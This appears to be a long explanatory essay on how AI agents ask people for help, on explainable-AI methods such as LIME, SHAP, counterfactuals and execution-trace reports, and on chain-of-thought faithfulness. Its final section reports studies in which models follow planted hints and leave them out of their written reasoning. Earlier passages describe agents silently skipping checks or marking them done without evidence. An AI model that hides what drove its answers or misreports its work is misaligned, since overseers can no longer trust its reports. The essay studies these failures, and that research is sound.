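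Models have improved a lot since April. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking on 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 was first with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks passed. Claude Opus 4.6 had 38.33 and GPT-5.4 had 9.67. These scores don't match the April figures, so it is safest to compare models only within the ranking. Newer versions haven't always done better. Claude Opus 4.8 had 35.33, no improvement on Opus 4.6. The ranking doesn't include scores for models given full information, so it is hard to say how many of the leaders' remaining failures come from not asking.

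Even a perfect score would leave two of the three abilities largely untested. One is judging whether a gap is worth a question. Many gaps in real work aren't, but every planted blocker prevents the task from succeeding, so a model that notices one is always right to ask. The other is giving a colleague enough context to answer. The simulated colleague already has the answers, so "How long is a quick pit stop?" gets full marks, even though a human colleague might need to know which report the question came from and what depends on the answer.

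### Deciding whether to ask

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the wording of a request affects whether it is worth sending. Suppose an AI must fill in a value that it can't look up. Its best guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, and an error takes 10 hours to fix. If it asks a colleague vaguely, she spends half an hour working out what the problem is and still gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. If it explains what it needs and why, she spends a quarter of an hour and gives the wrong answer 2% of the time.

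| Option | Colleague's time | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0 hours | 0.20 × 10 = 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Vague request | 0.5 hours | 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Explained request | 0.25 hours | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 hours | 0.45 hours |

The vague request is no better than guessing. More generally, asking pays when

chance of a wrong guess > chance of a wrong answer + (time to answer ÷ cost of an error)

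With vague requests, the right-hand side is 0.15 + 0.05, so the AI should ask only if its guess is more than 20% likely to be wrong. With explained requests, it is 0.02 + 0.025, so the threshold falls to 4.5%. An AI that explains its requests badly therefore has good reason to ask less often, and teaching it to ask more would only waste people's time.

Researchers on "learning to defer" have studied this kind of choice for years. They train a system together with a rule for passing some cases to an expert. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends the idea to a language model that can hand over to a stronger model, rather than a person, partway through an answer. When the answer is nearly finished, the model should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the chance that the expert is right, γ is the penalty for handing over and L is the loss from an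 error. This is the rule above, rearranged. Earlier in the answer the threshold is higher, because carrying on would also use computing time.

Shaikh treats q and γ as fixed, but with a human helper they depend on how clear the request is. A clear request saves time and makes a right answer more likely.

The rule works only if the system can estimate its own chance of being right. Shaikh proves a limit on how much a poor estimate can add to the expected loss. The limit depends on calibration, meaning how closely the estimates match reality. A well-calibrated system is right about 80% of the time when it gives itself an 80% chance. In the toy example, a system that believes its guess is 2% likely to be wrong, when the true figure is 20%, will guess and lose 2 hours on average instead of 0.45. Better handover rules won't fix such confident errors, which Shaikh names as the main obstacle and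 which Trinh and colleagues also found in the GPT models.

### When several agents need the same person

The toy example also assumes that the colleague is available. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers one person overseeing several agents, each of which lacks a piece of information. In each period, an agent can search the records for that information or do work that doesn't depend on it, and can have a question waiting at the same time. The person is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. Delays, searches and interruptions all carry a penalty.

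Searching becomes less promising with each failure. Let p be the chance that the answer is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

p × α × (1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds falls from 30% at first to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. How long an agent should keep searching before it asks for help depends largely on the cost of interrupting. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, each period of delay costs 1 and the agent has nothing else to do. It should ask at once if an interruption costs up to 1.5, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8.

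It can be better for an agent with other work to do to ask a person sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for the answer, whereas searching would take time away from that work. An agent with nothing else to do may as well search first. In one example, adding one unit of work changes the best first move from searching to asking, and raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

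The agents also can't simply rank their own questions by urgency. A person or program has to look at the whole queue, because a new question can change the best order. Suppose agent A has an urgent task and will probably find its answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and probably won't find its answer there. If they are the only two, the person should answer A first. If agent C then joins with a question that only a person can answer, the person should start with B. A will probably find its answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C.

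Wang and colleagues designed a method for managing the queue that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. Across 864 simulated cases, its costs were on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18–31% below those of three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested the method with language-model agents that chose suppliers and a scripted human who answered them. When searching was expensive, the method saved 11% on average compared with letting each agent decide for itself if the human was seldom free, but nothing if the human was always free. The 11% comes from ten sets of tasks with widely varying results, although it is close to the 9% that their model predicts.

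In this model, every answer is correct and no agent acts on a guess, but commercial systems do guess. In a September 2026 announcement, OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra as able to ask a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it goes ahead on "sensible assumptions where appropriate" but waits when the decision is consequential. This is a reasonable way to treat a busy person, provided that the finished work lists the assumptions so that the person knows where the system guessed.

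### Saying what is wrong

Researchers were working on how to word help requests before language models could write them. In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014) had small robots assemble IKEA tables and ask a person for help when they failed. The robots' software detected failures by checking, before and after each step, whether the parts were where they should be. It then chose from a prepared list an action the person could take to let the robots continue, such as handing them a particular table leg, but putting that action into words was the hard part.

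A natural approach is to choose the sentence that best fits the action. But "Give me the white leg" fits perfectly well even if there are three white legs in the room. Tellex and colleagues instead chose the sentence that a listener was least likely to misread:

score = (fit with the readings in which the listener does what the robot needs) ÷ (fit with all possible readings)

Suppose "the white leg" fits each of three legs with a strength of 0.9. Its score is 0.9 ÷ 2.7, or one third. "The white leg that is on the black table" might fit the right leg with a strength of 0.8 and the other two with 0.05 each, which gives 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or 0.89. The longer sentence fits the right leg slightly less well but is much harder to misunderstand. (These strengths are invented, but the software computed its own from a model of how people use words.)

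Tellex and colleagues tested the requests online by showing people a scene and a request, then asking which of five videos showed the action the robot wanted. With "Help me", 21% of people chose the right video, about the rate expected by chance. A fixed template, such as "Please hand me part 2", raised this to 47%, the best-fitting sentence to 52% and the sentence chosen for its listener to 64%. Requests that the researchers wrote by hand reached 94%, well above the method's 64%. Many of the method's failures came from small ambiguities, such as describing a leg as "near" the table when it could also be under it.

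Sixteen people then worked on their own assembly task while the robots interrupted them. Half heard only "Please help me", and the other half heard specific requests. The share of interventions without a mistake was 57% with the vague request and 78% with the specific ones. People who heard specific requests also responded faster and solved more of the problems within a minute, but with eight people in each group, those differences could be due to chance. One participant who heard the vague request complained that the robots couldn't communicate "the actual problem they have".

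The specific requests didn't explain the problem either. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" tells the helper what to do but not why. That is enough if the robot is right about what it needs, as these robots usually were, because programmers had listed the remedies in advance. But if the remedy is wrong or unknown, the helper needs to know the reason for the request.

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied the case in which the robot can't identify the remedy. They showed 70 people, recruited online, a simulated robot that was supposed to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter but got stuck. Participants named the cause and chose a solution for six failures without any explanation, then did the same for twelve more in one of five groups. The first group still got no explanation. The second read which action had failed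 ("Robot could not find the object"). The third also read the context ("because the object is hidden from view"). The fourth read the failed action and the last successful one, scanning the nearby objects. The fifth read the failed action, the context and the last successful action.

Context made the clearest difference, improving people's ability to name the cause compared with no explanation (p = 0.0012) and with explanations that lacked it (p = 0.014). It also helped them choose a solution, compared with no explanation (p = 0.007). Explanations that mentioned the last successful action also beat no explanation, on both causes (p = 0.003) and solutions (p = 0.006). Das and colleagues conclude that the combination of context and recent history works best, particularly for faults inside the robot that nobody can see. The combination had the strongest results, but the evidence for context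 is firmer than the evidence for history, since they report no significant gain from adding history to an explanation that already gives the context.

Naming the failed action did so little because anyone watching can already see that the robot hasn't found the milk. They can't tell whether the milk is behind something or missing altogether, and those problems have different solutions.

In a second study with 41 people, Das and colleagues trained a small neural network to write the explanations from the robot's internal data. People named causes about as well with these as with hand-written ones, although groups of 12 to 15 people are too small to rule out a modest difference. The networks they trained produced the intended explanation 82% of the time on average. Some errors named the wrong cause, such as reporting that a hidden object was too far away. A helper who believes that will move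 the object closer, and the robot still won't see it, so a help request has to be faithful as well as clear.

### What a request should contain

Language models can word a request for help in any way, so designers have begun to specify its parts. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format for messages from AI agents to people. Every request has three fields: the reason (why the agent is asking), the context (what has happened) and the required input (what the person needs to do). The agent sends a request when its confidence in its next action falls below a threshold, when the action would be irreversible, or when it is stuck in a loop or has run out of steps.

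The format also has four types of message. After a request for permission, the agent waits until someone allows or refuses the action. The agent uses a clarification to have someone choose between options, and a solicitation to get something missing, such as a file. It uses a notification only to inform people, and carries on working. A directory lists the expertise, availability and contact details of people willing to help, so an agent can find the right person instead of posting to a general channel.

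Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated fault in an online shop's checkout service. The agent traces the fault to the service's configuration, searches the directory for someone who can help, and finds an engineer called Bob. It then works out a fix, but the fix could belong in either of two files, one for the live service and one for a trial version. Its confidence in editing either is below the threshold of 0.8, so it sends Bob a short summary with two buttons. Bob picks the live version, and the agent corrects that file. Restarting the live service is on the list of critical actions, so the agent then asks Bob for permission and shows him exactly what it has changed.

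This is only a demonstration, because Liang and colleagues don't measure whether Bob would have done worse with an ordinary message. Wang and colleagues' work also exposes a weakness in the example. The agent had tools for inspecting the system, so it might have found out for itself which file was in use.

A required field ensures that a request includes a reason, but the reason may not be useful. An agent could fill the field with "confidence below 0.8", which wouldn't help Bob. He would know what to check if it wrote "two files could control this service, and I can't tell which is live". Contradictions are also hard to fit into the format. If an agent reduces the conflict between clause 14 and the insurance policy to a choice between two buttons, the lawyer may not think of a third answer, such as negotiating a cap that the insurer would accept.

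No format helps if the agent doesn't report the problem. This is worse for the person receiving the work than a vague request. If the contract system couldn't open the insurance policy and doesn't report this, the lawyer will take the lack of a comment on clause 14 to mean that the clause and the policy agree.

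## The main methods for explaining AI and what each one shows

When the contract system returns a contract with no comment on clause 14, the lawyer may want to know which words influenced the review, what change would have led to a different result, or whether the system opened the insurance policy. These questions need different methods. The table gives an example of what she could learn from each main method.

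| Her question | Method | What she might learn | What she still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Feature attribution | The supplier's name raised the risk score more than the missing cap did | Whether the name should count |
| What would change the result? | Counterfactual explanation | With a £2 million cap, the system would accept the clause | Whether £2 million is a sensible cap |
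| What rule does the system follow? | Readable model | The whole rule, including how it treats other contracts | Whether the rule is sound |
| What happened inside the network? | Internal analysis | A part of the network that responds to the supplier's name influenced the result | What most of the rest of the network did |
| Why this plan and not that one? | Contrastive questions and model reconciliation | Renegotiating comes first because the insurer takes six weeks to reply | Whether the six weeks is correct |
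| What does the conclusion rest on? | Argument graph | The policy's exclusion is the only argument against the clause | Whether the system overlooked an argument |
| Where can I check this? | Source citation | The exclusion is on page 9 of the policy | Whether the system relied on page 9 |
| What reasons does the system give? | Written rationale | A line of reasoning that she can check | Whether that reasoning produced the result |
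| What did the system do? | Report on its activity log | It failed to open the policy and carried on | Why it carried on |

### Which inputs mattered

Feature attribution divides an output among the inputs according to how much each contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME, which can explain a single output of any model by testing variations of the input. For a piece of text, it works in four steps:

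1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with some words removed at random.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Find a simple formula that gives each word a score and adds the scores up, and that comes as close as possible to the model's outputs while using only a few words.

The word scores are the explanation. If f(z) is the model's output for a copy z and g(z) is the formula's estimate, LIME chooses the formula that makes this sum as small as possible:

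Σ closeness(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The model correctly sorted 94% of the test posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. LIME could expose the contract system's reliance on a supplier's name in the same way.

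LIME has limits that its inventors acknowledge. If the model's behaviour changes sharply even among similar inputs, no simple sum will describe it well, so they suggest reporting how well the sum fits. LIME also fails if it removes the wrong kind of pieces. For example, removing patches of a photograph can't explain why a model labels sepia pictures "retro", because the tint is everywhere. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that LIME's random sampling makes the explanation uncertain, so a second run may rank the words differently.

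In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a sum of contributions from the input features. They proposed SHAP, which sets these contributions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

For example, a contract system might give a standard contract a risk score of 20. Adding unlimited liability alone raises the score to 50, adding automatic renewal alone raises it to 30, and adding both raises it to 80. Unlimited liability therefore adds 30 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second. The Shapley value averages these, so it attributes 40 of the extra 60 points to unlimited liability.

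| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 50 − 20 = 30 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| B first, then A | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 40 | 20 |

With n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when the system has only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, each share is one half.

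Lundberg and Lee show that only this division has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, missing inputs get nothing, and an input's contribution never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more. But the lawyer could still misread B's contribution of 20 as the amount the score would fall if the renewal clause were deleted from this contract. Deleting it would lower the score by 30, from 80 to 50. The two clauses together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley values split that extra amount between them without showing it separately.

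SHAP also has practical problems. An exact calculation covers every combination of inputs, which for 30 clauses means more than a billion, so software usually estimates the values. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works for every model. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with averages over other cases. A common shortcut treats the inputs as unrelated, which in medicine could mean averaging over patients who are both male and pregnant.

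Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, make a more basic objection. One of their examples is a model with two inputs:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When both inputs are 1, the output can change only if input 1 changes. Yet SHAP gives input 1 a score of 0 and input 2 a score of 0.25. SHAP starts from the average output, 0.75. Learning input 1 first raises the expected output to 1, but learning it after input 2 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. SHAP averages these two effects, which cancel out.

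SHAP's arithmetic is correct, but it measures changes in an average, and someone asking about this case probably wants to know what decided it. Létoffé and colleagues would replace the average with a logical test of whether the known inputs guarantee the output, which would give input 1 all the credit. Their example shows that SHAP can mislead, but not how often it does so in practice.

In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured whether attributions stay consistent when the data is altered slightly. Their models sorted job adverts into IT jobs and others. The ranking of important words stayed much the same for a simple statistical model (a correlation of 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61). Consistency is useful, but it doesn't show that the attributions are correct.

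### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. Software finds it by solving

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where x is the actual input, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two inputs.

Suppose a system gives a contract 20 points for every £1 million of liability and 10 for every year it lasts, and accepts contracts with 80 points or fewer. A four-year contract with liability capped at £3 million gets 100 points, so the system rejects it. Lowering the cap to £2 million or shortening the contract to two years would get it accepted. The system shows the lawyer whichever change is smaller according to its distance measure, d. Lowering the cap is smaller if d treats £1 million as equal to one year, but shortening the contract is smaller if d treats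 £1 million as equal to three years. The designers' choice of d therefore determines which change the lawyer sees, and the supplier might find the other one easier to accept.

A counterfactual explanation can supply what a true but unhelpful reason leaves out. Suppose a system rejects any contract that has no liability cap or falls under foreign law, and this contract has both faults. "It has no cap" is enough to explain the rejection, but if a lawyer adds only a cap, the system will reject the contract again. A counterfactual explanation would list both changes she needs to make.

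Létoffé and colleagues define both kinds of answer formally. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the output. A contrastive explanation, which is close to a counterfactual, is a set of inputs that someone would have to change to get a different output. In both cases, no input can be left out of the set. The contract example has two abductive explanations (no cap, and foreign law) and one contrastive explanation (both together). Every contrastive explanation shares at least one input with every abductive one, so software can compute all the explanations of one kind from a complete list of the other.

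Contrastive explanations are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered, often slightly, to change a model's answer. The smallest change that alters the answer may therefore be one that no lawyer would consider relevant, such as renaming a heading. A developer would want to know about that weakness, but a supplier could also exploit it.

### Models that people can read

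Another approach is to use a model that needs no separate explanation, such as a short list of rules, a points system or a small decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 article, where she urged people to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She argued that an explanation that matched a black box in every case would be just as complicated, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases, and its users don't know which. Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements, such as a person's age.

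Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, accept part of this argument. They write that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and they aim only for accuracy near the input in question. Rudin's case is strong when the decision depends on a dozen known facts, but weaker when the system must read a sixty-page contract, because nobody has a short list of rules that can do that. A compromise is to have a language model extract the facts, such as the size of the cap, and have a readable rule make the decision. The lawyer can then check each fact against the contract and the rule against the company's policy.

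Someone who can read a model may still not understand it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that experts can be far too confident in their understanding of explanation methods they helped design.

Editing a model may help people understand it. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a system that approximates a neural network with a decision tree and lets users rewrite the tree's rules. The system turns the edited rules back into a network and can then suggest better thresholds or a different arrangement of the branches. In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules, with or without suggestions, understood the model better than those who could only read them.

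Editing also lets users add their own mistakes. In an earlier study, 14 participants wrote rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones learned from data. An expert might be right to do so if the data are poor, but these participants were in their twenties and recruited from a university, and some didn't know what a normal blood pressure was.

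### What happens inside the network

Developers can use attribution and counterfactual methods without looking inside a model, but they can also study its activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. One approach is to look for a concept people already have. To find out whether an X-ray network has learned to recognise chest drains, researchers can collect images with and without drains and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two groups using only the activations. If the probe succeeds, the network contains information about drains.

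A network's activations can contain information about a drain without the network using it to make a diagnosis. TCAV tests how sensitive a particular diagnosis is to shifting the activations in the "drain" direction. Chaduvula and colleagues caution that concept methods typically find associations without showing how a network uses a concept.

These methods find only the concepts that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a second network that builds its own dictionary of patterns, called features. It rewrites the activations x as a sum

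x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature from the dictionary and nearly all the amounts a are zero. Training reduces the error in this approximation while penalising the use of many features at once. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The names are their interpretations, and whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce remains unexplained.

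An attribution graph shows how such features influenced one another and the output. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model that is now old. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the graph alone, because they changed the supposed cause and saw the expected effect. But they reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

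For now, this kind of analysis is more useful to a developer or an accident investigator than to a lawyer with a deadline, because it requires access to the network and a specialist to interpret the results. Chaduvula and colleagues add that it explains a single step of a model's work, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps.

### Why this plan and not that one

Kambhampati observes in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) that much research on explainable AI produces "pointing explanations", which show, for example, the part of an image that led to a diagnosis. Someone working alongside a system that makes plans is more likely to ask why it chose one plan over another.

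Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, answers questions about a plan by planning again. If an engineer asks why a maintenance plan drains a tank before replacing a valve, the software adds a rule against draining the tank, looks for the best plan that obeys it, and compares the two plans. The engineer might learn that the job would take seven hours without draining the tank, instead of five. Sarwar covers eight kinds of question, such as why the plan includes an action, why it doesn't do that action sooner or replace it with another, and whether a quicker plan exists.

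When the planner finds no alternative, either none exists or the search failed. Sarwar studies hybrid systems, which combine separate actions with continuous changes such as a draining battery. No procedure can settle every planning problem of this kind, so Sarwar adds a check that can prove, within set limits, that no plan exists. Without this check, the engineer could not tell whether the planner had missed an alternative.

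A plan can also seem wrong because the person and the system have different information. Model reconciliation computes the difference and tells the person only as much of it as they need. If M is the person's picture of the task and π is the system's plan, the software looks for

the smallest set of corrections E such that π makes sense given M + E

Kambhampati illustrates this with a robot searching a damaged building while a human commander monitors it from elsewhere. Both start with the same map, but the robot finds debris blocking the shortest route and takes another. It may also have found a flooded room and a broken lift, neither of which affects the route. Sending the whole updated map would make the blockage harder to notice, so the robot reports only the blocked corridor. It could also clear the debris and take the expected route, which would need no explanation but would take longer.

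Model reconciliation suits the conflict between clause 14 and the insurance policy. If the lawyer thinks the policy covers unlimited liability, correcting that one belief would show her why the system flagged the clause. But the method brings the person's understanding closer to the system's, which is a mistake if the system has misread the policy. A professional working with the system should therefore be able to reject the correction.

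The software also needs a formal model of the task and an estimate of what the person believes. A search robot can start with a map it shares with its commander. An agent built on a language model usually has no formal model of its task, and it would have to guess what the lawyer knows.

### Reasons that a person can attack

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes systems whose conclusions people can dispute one argument at a time. A language model reads the documents and writes out arguments, noting which ones support or attack others. A separate program, the solver, then applies fixed rules to determine which arguments to accept. In a simple version of those rules, an argument is rejected if an accepted argument attacks it.

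One medical example starts with the conclusion that a doctor should prescribe a certain drug. Two arguments support it, that the patient's symptoms match a condition and that the drug treats that condition well. If the doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication (a reason to avoid the drug), this new argument defeats the second one and the conclusion may change. If the doctor then adds that the patient's genetic profile makes the risk small, this defeats the contraindication argument and the recommendation can return.

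This comes close to letting users challenge an assumption and see how the conclusion changes, as Mirsky and colleagues asked. It also partly avoids the problem of faithfulness. The solver reaches its conclusion from the graph alone, so the graph faithfully explains that step. The graph doesn't explain why the language model wrote those arguments and left out others, and a missing contraindication is harder to notice than a wrong one.

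The proposal is a vision paper and does not test a finished system. Vasileiou and colleagues acknowledge that inspecting and correcting arguments could take longer than working alone. They also cite research in which language models did well on individual steps of preparing an argument but worse when the steps were done in sequence, because errors carried over.

One design gives each argument a pointer to the passage it came from. Citations like these are the easiest explanations for a professional to use, because lawyers and scientists already know how to check them. If the system cites page 9 of a policy as excluding unlimited liability, a lawyer can open that page and see whether it does. If it does, she has a justification, even if the system reached its view in some other way and found the passage afterwards. To find out whether the system depended on page 9, someone would have to remove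 the page and run the review again.

### What the surveys say about testing

Surveys of these methods often cover only part of the field. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) draws on 105 works about methods such as LIME and SHAP, and discusses counterfactuals and internal analysis only where they help define its scope. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) leaves out readable models that make the decision themselves. Neither would be much help to a hospital choosing between a readable model and a black box with a separate explanation method.

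Surveys consistently show that researchers rarely test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and searched their titles and abstracts for terms such as "user evaluation". Only 253 papers contained such terms, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers found, had tested an explanation with people.

The true share is probably higher, because the search would miss a paper that described its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested their methods with users. Even that is low for methods meant to help people understand something. The quality of the tests is also a concern, since some papers had only two or three experts as participants and others simply asked people whether they found the system explainable.

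For tests that don't involve people, Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* that researchers had no agreed way to measure how accurately an explanation describes a model. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review of 381 papers in which only 5% focused on evaluating explanation methods in any depth. For a professional choosing a method, its popularity is therefore weak evidence that it works.

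### Explaining many steps

Most older methods explain one output from one input, such as a diagnosis from a scan. When an agent reviews a contract, it opens files, makes notes, searches, edits and changes its plan, and each step depends on earlier ones. Surveys and comparisons from 2026 conclude that explanations of single outputs, even taken together, don't explain this kind of work as a whole.

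In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) explain why Shapley values, which divide credit for a result among a system's parts, fail for agentic systems. Calculating them requires measuring how the system performs with any of its parts missing. An agent with separate parts for reading documents, planning and editing can do nothing without all three. The formula would then give each part a third of the credit, which doesn't show which part caused a mistake.

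Explaining each part separately doesn't solve the problem either. One explanation highlights pixels, another words, and a third lists actions, and there is no common scale for comparing them. Errors can also surface long after they occur. Zhu and colleagues describe a misreading that affects the agent's reasoning after two steps, its choice of tool after four, and the result after seven. An explanation of the seventh step could be accurate and still not mention the misreading.

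Chaduvula and colleagues compared the two approaches on agents handling airline customers' requests. A language model read the log of each run and marked which of six kinds of problem had occurred, without knowing whether the run had succeeded. Losing track of the state of the task, for example by working from an outdated booking, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and runs with this problem succeeded about half as often as runs without it. When the researchers applied SHAP to the same marks, it showed which problems were associated with failure overall, but not what had gone wrong in a particular run. The comparison is small and depends on the marks being right, but a lawyer with a faulty contract needs to know what went wrong in the run that produced it.

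Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, turn such logs into reports for users. Their software breaks the user's request into separate requirements. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent acted as if a requirement was met and whether the log contains evidence that it was, and it must point to the log entries that support each answer. A conventional program throws out any answer without a valid pointer and then assigns a label. In simplified form, the labels work like this:

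| Did the agent act as if the requirement was met? | Is there evidence in the log? | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Grounded | It read the policy and marked the check as done |
| Yes | No | Ungrounded | It failed to open the policy and marked the check as done |
| No | Yes | Missed evidence | It read the exclusion but kept looking for it |
| No | No | Genuine gap | It failed to open the policy and left the check open |

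An "ungrounded" label would have told the lawyer that the log contained no evidence of the agent comparing clause 14 with the policy.

To test the reports, Vineis and colleagues had people fill in the same kind of report by hand from 32 logs. For an agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, the software's reports matched 90% of the human entries on average. Reports from the same language model, prompted to fill in the whole form at once, matched 8%. One wrong detail made an entry count as an error, so entries counted as errors could still be partly right. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was small, and a stronger one might do better at filling in the whole form at once.

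The method's accuracy depends on what the log records. Its reports matched 84% of the human entries for a second agent, which planned before acting, but 64% for a third, whose logs mainly recorded its reasoning and didn't show its tool calls explicitly. The tasks were all short-answer questions, which are easier to divide into requirements than a contract review. Vineis and colleagues also don't try to judge whether the agent's answer is correct, so a report could mark every requirement as grounded even if the agent had relied on an out-of-date policy.

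The software also uses the agent's later actions to infer what the agent considered settled. But an agent that believed it had checked the policy could leave the same record of actions as one that gave up on the policy to save time. To tell them apart, the lawyer would have to read the reasons the agent wrote down while it worked, and those may not be the reasons that determined its actions.

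## Whether an AI's stated reasons are its real ones

An agent reviewing a contract may write that it can't open the insurance policy and will treat clause 14 as acceptable. This is part of its chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer or next action. To find out whether the model acted on the reason it wrote, researchers have to change the input or the text and see what else changes, because reading the text can't settle the question.

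### Planting a hint

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. The researchers had reordered the options so that the correct answer in every example had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the letter was wrong, the models still wrote detailed justifications for it.

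Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic turned to newer models, trained to reason at length, in their 2025 paper "Reasoning models don't always say what they think". Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reused their design, which works like this:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
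3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

In Chen's paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged the hint 79% of the time when it was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 36% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before.

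DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness in Young's study, nearly twice Chen's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, but the choice of grader also affects the score. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reran the test on thirty models in 2026, had two language models grade the same R1 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgement of the hints than Claude 3 Opus, whose result was close to Chen's. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and grader were used.

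Anthropic had written that its newer models hardly used such hints. Redwood found that every Claude model it tested still followed some of them, though less often than the older models had. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models tested, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, and the summaries may have left out some mentions of the hints.

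Redwood also compared correct hints with incorrect ones, and all thirty models disclosed the correct ones less often, by a median of 34 percentage points. Some of that gap may arise because a model that failed a question once can solve it on a second try without using the hint, and so has nothing to disclose. Leaving out questions that a model sometimes got right unaided reduced the gap to 19 points. So written reasoning seems least informative when a hidden influence has led to a correct answer, which is also when a checker has the least reason to be suspicious.

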